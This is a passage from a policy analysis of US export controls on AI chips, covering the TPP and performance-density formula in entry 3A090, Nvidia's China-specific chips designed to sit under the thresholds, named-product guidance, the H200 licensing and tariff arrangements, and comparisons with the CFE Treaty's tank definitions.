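- Performance density: 15,830 ÷ 814 mm² = about 19.4

Both scores are roughly 3.3 times the main thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92. The later H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its scores are identical.

### October 2022: computing power and connections

The first version of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early form of TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with chips other than memory.

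The second test made sense because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly have to send each other their results. The A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the Bureau may well have set both thresholds to cover it.

The rule applied only to chips that met both tests, so a maker could avoid it by designing a chip that failed one. In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 with the same limit, followed in March 2023. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the faster speed, so a software setting that buyers could undo would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

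The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, about 15,830, which was more than three times the threshold. The rule set no limit on computing power for a chip with slow enough links. It put chips like the H800 in a lower category, but that category required a licence only for countries such as Iran and North Korea. The CFE Treaty was stricter about equipment that narrowly missed a definition, since a vehicle slightly too light to be a tank could still count as a heavy armament combat vehicle.

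Slow links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then the Bureau had concluded that the first formula was too narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips the rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did.

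### October 2023: computing power and density

The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough to cover a chip. The A800 and the H800 both came under control. The Bureau told one commenter that it was retaining the link-speed test, but the thresholds in the same document omit it, and JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* also reports that the rule removed it.

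The Bureau added performance density because it expected buyers to try another workaround, combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. If a maker divided an H100 into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, and the 2022 rule would not have covered any of them, however fast their links. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would still be 19.4, and the 2023 rule would put it in the strictest group.

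The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. If the maker divided the H100 into ten smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and the test would not apply. The buyer would then have to connect, power and cool ten times as many chips, which is presumably why the Bureau accepted the gap.

Within weeks of the new rule, the trade press reported details of three new Nvidia chips for China. The most powerful, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. It uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100 with much of the computing capacity disabled, so its density is 2.91.

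| Group | What the entry requires | Where the H20 falls short |
|---|---|---|
| .a, first test | TPP of at least 4,800 | TPP 51% below |
| .a, second test | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Density 51% below |
| .b, first test | TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | TPP 1.3% below |
| .b, second test | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | Density 9% below |

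The other two chips were fitted to different parts of the formula, and all three were too close to a threshold for it to be a coincidence. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the limit of 3.2. The L2 had a density of about 5.2, above the limit, but its TPP of 1,544 was under the 1,600 at which density starts to matter.

### What Nvidia did not have to give up

The H20 is much weaker than the H100 on the measures in the formula, but as good or better on the measures the formula omits.

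| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Not covered | Covered |
| H200 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Covered | Covered |
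| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Not covered | Not covered |

Once link speed no longer counted, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second and faster memory than the H100.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, matters most for running a model after training. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so for a single user it can produce at most about 57 tokens per second. An H100 can produce about 48. The H20 is nearly a fifth faster at this task, though it has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

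The comparison changes when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Arithmetic speed then becomes the limit. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two for each parameter, and an H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it cannot exceed about 2,100 tokens per second in total. It reaches that limit at about 37 users. Beyond about 44 users the H100 is faster, with a limit of around 14,000 tokens per second. These are theoretical maximums. In practice a chip must also reread each user's conversation as it generates text, which uses more memory bandwidth and so favours the H20.

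Training depends more heavily on arithmetic, so TPP is a reasonable guide for that purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it was revising the thresholds to control chips used for AI training. But many newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes fast token generation more valuable than it was in 2023.

The entry does restrict fast memory when exporters sell it separately. Group .c covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package, but exempts memory packaged with a processor if processing is the main function. For a few months after the Bureau added group .c in December 2024, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy the memory alone but could buy it attached to an H20 without one. That ended in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that the H20 itself needed a licence. A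 later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets limits on both memory bandwidth and TPP that the Bureau uses to decide how to treat licence applications for China.

### Number formats and die area

Chips can usually perform twice as many operations per second if the numbers are half as long. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed by the bit length gives the same TPP, so a maker cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in a slower format. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

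The 2022 version was less clear. It defined the bit length as that of the longest "input or output". AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reader could have scored the A100 at 9,984 instead of 4,992, although an example in the same rule supported the lower figure. Companies also complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous, and in 2023 it limited the count to multiply-and-add operations and the bit length to that of the numbers being multiplied.

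Clearer drafting cannot solve a more basic problem with number formats, which is that TPP treats one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit operations or four 4-bit ones. Developers have found ways to train and run models using shorter numbers with little loss of quality, so for many purposes an 8-bit operation is now nearly as useful as a 16-bit one. A chip that performed 590 trillion 4-bit operations per second would have a TPP of 2,360, slightly less than the H20's, but twice the H20's arithmetic speed for a model that runs well on 4-bit numbers. The thresholds therefore loosen in practice as developers make better use of short numbers, even if the Bureau changes nothing.

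Chip designers can also adjust die area. The formula counts the whole die, including inactive parts, so Nvidia kept the H20's density down by using an H100 die with much of it disabled. On any die smaller than 740 mm², a chip with the same TPP would have had a density above 3.2 and fallen into group .b.

Adding silicon to lower a chip's density quickly becomes expensive. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 is outside the entry only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 2,900 mm² of silicon, over three and a half times the area of an H100 die. Advanced silicon is costly and factories have limited capacity, so few buyers would want such a chip if they had an alternative.

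Only dies with "non-planar" transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind in nearly all advanced chips, count towards the area. A chip made entirely with older, flat transistors has no applicable area to divide by, so presumably only the plain threshold of 4,800 can cover it. This gap probably matters little, because such chips use far more power for the same work.

### Chips designed or marketed for data centres

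Like the treaty's definition of a battle tank, 3A090 combines numbers with a test of purpose. If a chip is neither designed nor marketed for data centres, the entry covers it only if its TPP is at least 4,800, whatever its density. Graphics cards for video games often have a high density and would otherwise be covered from a TPP of 1,600. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to avoid controlling more and more of these chips as they improved.

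Nvidia designed another product to fit the exemption. In December 2023 it released the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores than its RTX 4090 gaming card and a TPP of about 4,710, down from about 5,285. The RTX 4090D's density of about 7.7 would put it in the strictest group if Nvidia sold it for data centres, but it is not covered because it is a gaming card.

The entry defines neither "designed" nor "marketed". Because "or" joins the two words, a maker cannot exempt a data-centre chip just by advertising it to gamers. But the test depends on the maker's intentions, so a buyer who fits gaming cards into servers does not change their classification. CFE inspectors, by contrast, could check a physical feature by looking inside a vehicle to see whether it still had seats.

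The Bureau also considers purpose when a covered chip is part of a larger product. A general-purpose computer containing even one covered chip is itself covered. The Bureau refused a commenter's request to exempt civilian products with a single such chip, because companies could then have exported restricted chips inside other equipment. The Bureau does not treat network switches or DNA sequencers as computers, so the rule for computers does not apply to them.

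### Earlier formulas for computers

The United States controlled computers by formula long before it controlled AI chips. In the 1990s it measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit for military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia was 2,000 in 1996 and, after a series of increases, 190,000 in 2002.

The government had to keep raising the limit because ordinary products kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

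The measure also went out of date. In 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that co-ordinate their export controls, agreed to replace it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a new unit, the weighted teraflop, with new limits that soon had to be raised too. The main limit started at 0.75 weighted teraflops. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* raised it after the president had sent Congress a report on the new figure in June 2016, as a 1997 law required. By the time companies commented on the first AI chip rule, the limit was 29 and about to rise to 70, more than 90 times the original.

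Computing performance has grown exponentially for decades, so a fixed performance threshold covers more ordinary products each year. The treaty's weight threshold for tanks did not have this problem, because tank weights do not grow nearly as fast.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has not raised the 4,800 threshold for AI chips since 2022, although it is becoming outdated. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in January 2025, scores about 6,700. One reason the Bureau has kept the threshold is a change in US policy. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had rejected the old "sliding scale" of staying only a couple of generations ahead of rivals and wanted as large a lead as possible. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau described its controls as consistent with that policy.

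If the government wants a growing lead, a fixed threshold serves that aim. The H20 has 15 per cent of the TPP of an H100, but less than 7 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's B200, which came out two years after the H100. However, a fixed threshold intended for data centres also covers more and more consumer products. The Bureau wrote in 2023 that it might have to re-evaluate its thresholds over time, and the earlier computer controls suggest that it will.

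### The case for a formula

A formula applies to products that nobody has announced yet. Nvidia unveiled the H200 in November 2023 and the B200 in March 2024, and 3A090 covered both from the start, so the Bureau did not have to amend the rule to add them by name. The CFE Treaty's definitions covered the Leclerc tank in the same way, while its list of tanks still omitted it fifteen years after signature.

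It also covers chips from companies the Bureau has never heard of. American export controls extend to many chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which most advanced chip factories use. The formula can apply to a new processor that a Chinese start-up orders from a factory in Taiwan, even if the processor has no product name yet, because it already has a TPP and a density.

A formula sets the same thresholds for all chipmakers. AMD, like its competitor Nvidia, had to produce a reduced chip for China, the MI308. If the Bureau named products instead, each company would have a reason to lobby to keep its own chips off the list and put its rivals' chips on it. A formula also lets a company work out a chip's status before spending several years and hundreds of millions of dollars designing it.

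Performance scores can also be added across chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or a mixture with the same total TPP. Regulators could use a list of names to define which chips count, but they would need a common unit to set a combined limit for different models.

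### Designing to the threshold

The obvious objection to a published threshold is that a chipmaker can see exactly how good a chip it can sell. Nvidia offered the A800 about a month after the Bureau published its threshold, and the Bureau took a year to respond.

Defenders of formulas can reply that a chip just below the threshold complies with the rule, and that a government that wants weaker chips should lower the threshold. The H20 partly supports this argument. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, plus the servers and electricity to run them, so for training, the 2023 formula achieved much of what the Bureau wanted.

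The H800 is a much better example for the critics. Nvidia escaped the 2022 rule by giving up some link speed while keeping all of the chip's computing power. The important difference between the two rules is how much the maker had to sacrifice to get below the threshold. A formula is easy to defeat if control depends on a feature that the maker can reduce without losing much.

The Bureau could add more features, such as memory bandwidth, and treat each as sufficient on its own to control a chip. That would have covered the H20, but it would also cover more chips that pose little risk. Commenters already found the 2022 rule complex, and one said that only a small group of experts could fully understand it.

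Another possibility is to replace the numbers with a general standard, such as "suitable for training advanced AI models". Chipmakers could not design precisely to such a standard, but it would have the same drawback as the treaty's "high cross-country mobility", because someone would have to judge each chip afterwards.

Unlike the CFE parties, the Bureau can change its rule without anyone else's consent. It published both versions of 3A090 as interim final rules, which take effect without a prior round of public comment. A badly chosen formula may therefore last only a year, whereas one treaty member's objection could keep a mistake in the Protocol indefinitely.

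### Relying on the maker's figures

Under 3A090, an exporter uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims for a chip in a manual or brochure. (The 2025 text reads "in annual or brochure", evidently a misprint.) The entry does not require anyone to test the chip. Similarly, under the CFE Treaty, each state supplied its own tank weights, and inspectors had no right to bring scales.

For most chips the arrangement is safe enough, because makers advertise the highest speed they can justify. But they have a reason to understate the speed when a lower figure would avoid a licence. A large company like Nvidia would risk heavy penalties and its reputation if it did so, and its customers would soon measure the real speed. A little-known designer that orders chips from a foreign factory would risk less by understating.

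In 2024, chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for another Chinese customer were found in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Under a rule the Bureau issued in response in January 2025, a factory or packaging company that wants to export an advanced chip must presume that the chip is in group .a and meant for data centres, unless the company can show otherwise.

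Under the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, the factory could do this with performance figures from a designer the Bureau had approved or authorised. Alternatively, it could show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that an approved company had packaged the chip or the factory had packaged it itself outside China and other embargoed countries. An H100 has 80 billion. The November 2026 rule closed some of these routes for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

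The factory can apply the transistor test without relying on the designer's honesty. It multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, and it knows both figures from its own production line. The result may be higher than the real number of transistors, but if it is under the limit, the real number must be too.

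## Regulating AI chips by named product

The United States has no official list of controlled AI chips like the CFE Treaty's lists of tanks and aircraft. Entry 3A090, the main licensing rule, defines them only by a formula. But American officials have named particular chips in guidance, in letters to manufacturers and in the explanations that accompany their rules, and manufacturers have made their own lists.

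The US government restricted chips by name before it introduced the formula. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that selling the A100 or H100 in China or Russia would require a licence, as would selling any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing power and link speed. The first version of the formula, with thresholds that the A100 just met, followed about six weeks later.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

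The closest American equivalent to the treaty's lists is a table of three chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). The table lists Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but misspells "Ascend" as "Ascent" in the last entry. The Bureau wrote the guidance for companies anywhere in the world that might buy or use a Chinese AI chip.

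General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item if they know of a breach of US export rules involving it. The Bureau reasons that advanced Chinese chips probably depend on American design software, or on factory equipment derived from American technology. If so, the designer needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory needed another to send back the finished chips. The Bureau presumes that nobody obtained those licences. A company that runs Ascend 910Cs in its data centre therefore risks fines, loss of its export privileges and prison sentences for its staff.

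The Bureau calls the list "illustrative" and "not exhaustive". Its warning covers every chip from a Chinese designer that meets the 3A090 formula, so the three names only save readers a calculation. That is useful for these chips because Huawei publishes much less about its processors than Nvidia does. The 910D was still in development when the Bureau listed it, so buyers could hardly have calculated its score themselves.

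The Bureau promised to update the list "as needed". In November 2025 the list still had the same three names, although Huawei had announced a successor, the Ascend 950, two months earlier. Huawei says the 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. That is well above the main threshold, so the Bureau's warning applies to the 950 even if the Bureau never lists it.

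Naming a chip also has less effect than naming equipment did under the treaty. The parties had agreed that the T-72 was a battle tank, so its owner could not argue otherwise. The presumption about an Ascend chip, however, no longer applies if the buyer confirms with the supplier that both licences existed. The Bureau said it would not pursue anyone who obtained one of these chips only to find out what it can do, for instance by taking it apart.

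### The H20 and its equivalents

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the thresholds in 3A090. The government wrote to the company instead of lowering the thresholds. Nvidia (2025) told investors it learned on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. It said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

According to Nvidia's summary, the demand also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Both features made the H20 good at running models, and the 3A090 formula leaves them out. Such letters bind only the company that receives them, but Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's reduced chip for China, the MI308, and its equivalents.

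Under the treaty's type rule, an entry for the T-72 covered every version of the tank, however it performed. The H20 demand works differently because it names a chip together with its equivalents. It covers chips that perform like an H20 even if they have nothing else in common with it, so the H20 is in effect a performance threshold.

It is hard for outsiders to apply, though. If the H20's own figures are the limits, the word "combination" adds nothing, because a chip that falls short of the H20 on both memory bandwidth and link speed also falls short on their sum. The letter probably sets separate figures that Nvidia's summary leaves out, and a rival chipmaker or customs officer would need to see them.

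The H20 had complied with the published rule, so Nvidia had built up stock and ordered more. It sold $4.6 billion worth in that quarter before the government's demand and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It also took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. A company that relies on a formula can lose a great deal if the government can also stop sales of a single product by letter.

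### Nvidia's lists for investors

American companies with publicly traded shares must tell investors about serious risks to their business, and for Nvidia that includes export controls. Its reports therefore translate the government's formulas into product names. In 2026 it told investors that the thresholds announced in October 2023 affected products "including, but not limited to":

- A100, A800, H100 and H800;
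- L4, L40 and L40S;
- RTX 4090;
- B200 and GB200 NVL72.

This helps anyone without the data sheets to hand. The L4, for example, is in the strictest group, though many buyers would assume that the controls do not cover a small server card with a TPP of only about 1,940. It is in that group because its die is also small, at about 294 mm², which gives it a performance density of about 6.6.

The formula covered the last two products on the list before Nvidia unveiled them. Nvidia later added their names but did not add the H200, although it has the same processor as the H100 and the formula plainly covers it. A freight company that treated the list as complete would conclude that it could send an H200 to Shanghai without a licence.

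Nvidia's lists have no legal force and cover only its own products. An exporter who relied on one and got a chip's status wrong would still have broken the rule.

### Case-by-case review for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence for both chips, but officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it.

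The Bureau of Industry and Security named the two products only when it explained the rule. The rule's summary describes its scope as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips". The legally binding text contains no product names and covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip must meet both limits, so one with a TPP of 15,000 and a bandwidth of 7,000 gigabytes per second would still face a presumption of denial.

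The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,920, 0.4 per cent below the limit, while the H200 is 25 per cent below it. The Bureau evidently started from the two products in the president's announcement and set round-number limits just above the stronger one's specifications.

Limits like these would normally encourage a manufacturer to design a chip for China that scored 20,990. The Bureau prevented this by tying exports to American sales. According to the summary, the chip had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The operative text leaves out that date, but for each product it caps the computing power an exporter may send to China at half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. An exporter that has sold 400,000 of a chip in the United States may therefore send 200,000 to China. Chips with no American sales can't be sent at all, so the H20, which Nvidia made only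 for China, does not seem to qualify, even though it has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP.

The exporter also has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer;
- the chips are not for military use, and no military user will have remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips physically secure;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

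The laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. This goes further than 3A090, which lets the exporter rely on the manufacturer's brochure. The application must also explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch, so a company cannot quietly sell a faster chip under an approved name.

In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia similarly argues that shutting it out of China helps its rivals win over customers and software developers, who then help those rivals compete elsewhere.

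But the H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Nine months earlier, the government had stopped sales of the H20 because of what China might do with it. Unless the tests and certificates make up for the difference, either that decision was too strict or the decision to allow H200 sales was too lax.

### A tariff that describes two chips by number

The president's 25 per cent charge on exports took the form of an import tariff. The government probably had little choice, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

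The arrangement works because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States after testing there, so Nvidia has to import the chips and pay the tariff before it can send them to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later re-export, but the president's order, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), rules that out for these chips.

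Importers who intend to use the chips in the United States mostly do not pay. The order exempts chips for large American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and several other uses.

The official reason for the tariff is that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs, which the White House considers a threat to national security. That does not explain why the tariff applies to what the order calls "a very narrow category" of chips. No product name appears in the order. A chip is subject to the tariff if it fits one of two ranges:

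| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| First range | Over 14,000 and under 17,500 | Over 4,500 and under 5,000 |
| Second range | Over 20,800 and under 21,100 | Over 5,800 and under 6,200 |

The H200 falls in the first range and the MI325X in the second. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* simply describes the measure as a tariff on chips including those two. Both ranges closely fit the manufacturers' published figures for the chips.

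| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January limits | Subject to the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 NVL | 13,370 | 4,800 | Yes | No |
| MI300X | 20,920 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The second range for TPP is only 300 points wide, or about 1.4 per cent of the MI325X's score. AMD's earlier MI300X has the same TPP and is excluded only because its memory is slower. The numbers seem to have been chosen to identify a particular product rather than to describe a class of chips.

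The White House copied its definition of TPP almost word for word from 3A090, including the misprint "annual or brochure". But 3A090 sets minimum scores, so a chipmaker can escape it only by making a chip worse. The tariff also sets maximums, so a chipmaker can escape it by making a chip better too. Nvidia could take the H200 out of the tariff's range by making its memory 5 per cent faster, and AMD could take the MI325X out by slowing it down by 0.6 per cent. Either company would then have to explain the change in its licence application, which is probably enough to discourage them.

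Because the tariff uses ranges instead of names, renaming the chips would not avoid it. But the ranges miss the H200 NVL, a version of the H200 for ordinary air-cooled servers. It has slightly less computing power, so its TPP is too low for the first range. A tariff on "the H200", with a clause like the treaty's on models and versions, would have included it.

### What happened to the H200

The US government granted the first licences for small numbers of H200s in February 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200.

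China's government then became the main obstacle. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason.

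The US Commerce Department's rule on remote access to foreign data centres, also issued that week, names no products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding controls on physical shipments by renting the same chips abroad. The rule also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, but Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for customers there with a US headquarters or parent company.

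Congress may soon go further. In July its leaders moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that such curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December.

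One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of what Faisal calls "Blackwell-calibre" chips for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper and includes the B200. The act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require exporters to track where their chips go or monitor their inventories. The third concerns chipmaking machines. None had become law by 5 December 2026.

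### What names are good for

A list of named products is easy to apply. An officer who opens a crate labelled "H20" can check the label against the list in seconds. To apply 3A090, the same officer would need technical data that no label carries, and would have to know what market the maker intended the chip for. Buyers, banks and freight companies have the same difficulty, and few employ anyone who could do the calculations 3A090 requires.

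When a rule lists a product by name, as the CFE Treaty's protocol lists the T-72 tank, governments have to check its technical characteristics only once. This helps most when those characteristics are hard to find out, as with Huawei's chips.

Names also allow a government to restrict one product without affecting others. The H20's TPP was just below a threshold. If the Bureau had lowered that threshold by 2 per cent, Nvidia could have disabled a few more processing cores and kept selling the chip. Lowering it far enough to prevent that would have affected many other products and still not have addressed the features that worried officials. The letter of April 2025 restricted the H20 immediately and did not affect other products.

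### How products escape a list

A company can rename a chip whenever it likes. If the October 2022 rule had listed only "A100" and "H100", Nvidia could have sold the same chips in China under new names without altering them. Because the rule used a formula instead, Nvidia at least had to slow down the chips' links to produce the A800 and the H800.

Renaming was a smaller problem for the treaty's negotiators than it is for chip regulators, because everyone would have recognised a renamed T-72 and the type rule would have covered it. But two chips with very different performance can look the same from the outside, and an H20 even uses the same die as an H100.

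Lists of named products can also be unclear about which versions they cover. Huawei has sold the Ascend 910B in several versions with different numbers of working cores. The Bureau's table has a single entry for the 910B and no sentence extending it to all models and versions, as the treaty has. This omission and the misspelling of the 910D do little harm while the list is only illustrative and the formula governs, but both would matter if the names alone decided what the controls covered.

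A list also leaves out companies that its drafters did not think of. All three chips named in the Ascend guidance are Huawei's, but Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads also design AI chips in China. A buyer who does not find a Cambricon chip in the table might wrongly conclude that it is safe to use.

Lists of chips would go out of date faster than lists of tanks. An army may keep a tank for forty years, whereas Nvidia now aims to release a new generation of data-centre products every year. The Bureau could update a list faster than the treaty's parties did because it needs no other government's consent, but someone would still have to notice each new chip, find out what it can do and add it.

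Smugglers can change a chip's label. In a case that US prosecutors announced in December 2025, workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on H100s and H200s with those of an invented brand. Relabelling is a problem for formulas as well as named lists, because an officer applying a formula would also look up the product on the label. Only a test of the chip itself, like the one in the January 2026 rule, avoids this problem.

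### Single products as bargaining counters

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the H20 and the H200 went through the following:

| Date | Chip | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | US government requires a licence |
| August 2025 | H20 | It begins to grant licences, and expects at least 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | H200 | President Trump announces sales for a 25 per cent fee |
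| January 2026 | H200 | Case-by-case review and the tariff begin |
| November 2026 | H200 | Nvidia stops shipments while China restricts imports |

Between April and August 2025 the government changed the terms on which it would let Nvidia sell the H20, although the chip's performance stayed the same. Officials told Nvidia they expected the 15 per cent, but the government published no regulation requiring it.

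Critics of such arrangements can argue that if H200s in China threaten American security, the tariff Nvidia pays does not reduce the threat. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures in the defence bill, wants the United States to stop sending advanced chips to China altogether. The administration answers that the sales are in the national interest and that the conditions keep the risk acceptable.

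Names make this kind of deal easier. If a president announces that China may buy the H200, the other side, the company and its shareholders all know at once what he is offering. Negotiating in public over a performance density of 5.92 would be much harder. Naming a product also gives its maker a great deal to gain from lobbying. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the government opened the way for the H200. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his, which Congress dropped from the previous year's defence package.

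Foreign governments can also treat each decision as part of a wider settlement. When the United States issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*). That rule used a formula, so using a formula does not keep politics out of a rule. The January limit of 21,000 also came from a deal over two chips.

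Bargaining over names can be useful. It produced the treaty's lists, including the exemption for thousands of Soviet MT-LBs, and without such concessions there might have been no treaty. But once the lists were agreed, no party could change an entry alone. By contrast, the American government can change a chip's status by letter, so a manufacturer or foreign government that dislikes a decision has good reason to keep pressing for another.

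## Using a definition and a list together for AI chips

The United States can change its chip rules on its own, but an international agreement would need terms that rival governments all accept. No such agreement exists. Several research groups have drafted one or studied how to verify one, and they mostly define the hardware by computing power. The CFE Treaty paired a definition with a named list. That approach could fill a gap in their work, although parts of it suit chips better than others.

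### How published drafts define covered chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed draft agreements. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would cap the scale of AI training and move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities.

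The draft describes AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and leaves a more precise definition to an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they rely on the total computing power of a group of chips. They measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to a TPP of 15,824. A cluster needs monitoring if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents, or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on a task.

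The draft gives examples of such clusters, including Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Two of those servers would contain exactly 16 H100s and fall just outside the rule. The named examples only illustrate the formula, as the Ascend chips do in the American guidance.

A second version of the definitions, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no memory limit and rounds the H100's TPP up to 15,840. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 H20s form a covered cluster under the memory limit, but it takes 108 without it. Because of the rounding, a cluster of 107 H20s is over the computing limit in the first version and under it in the second. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

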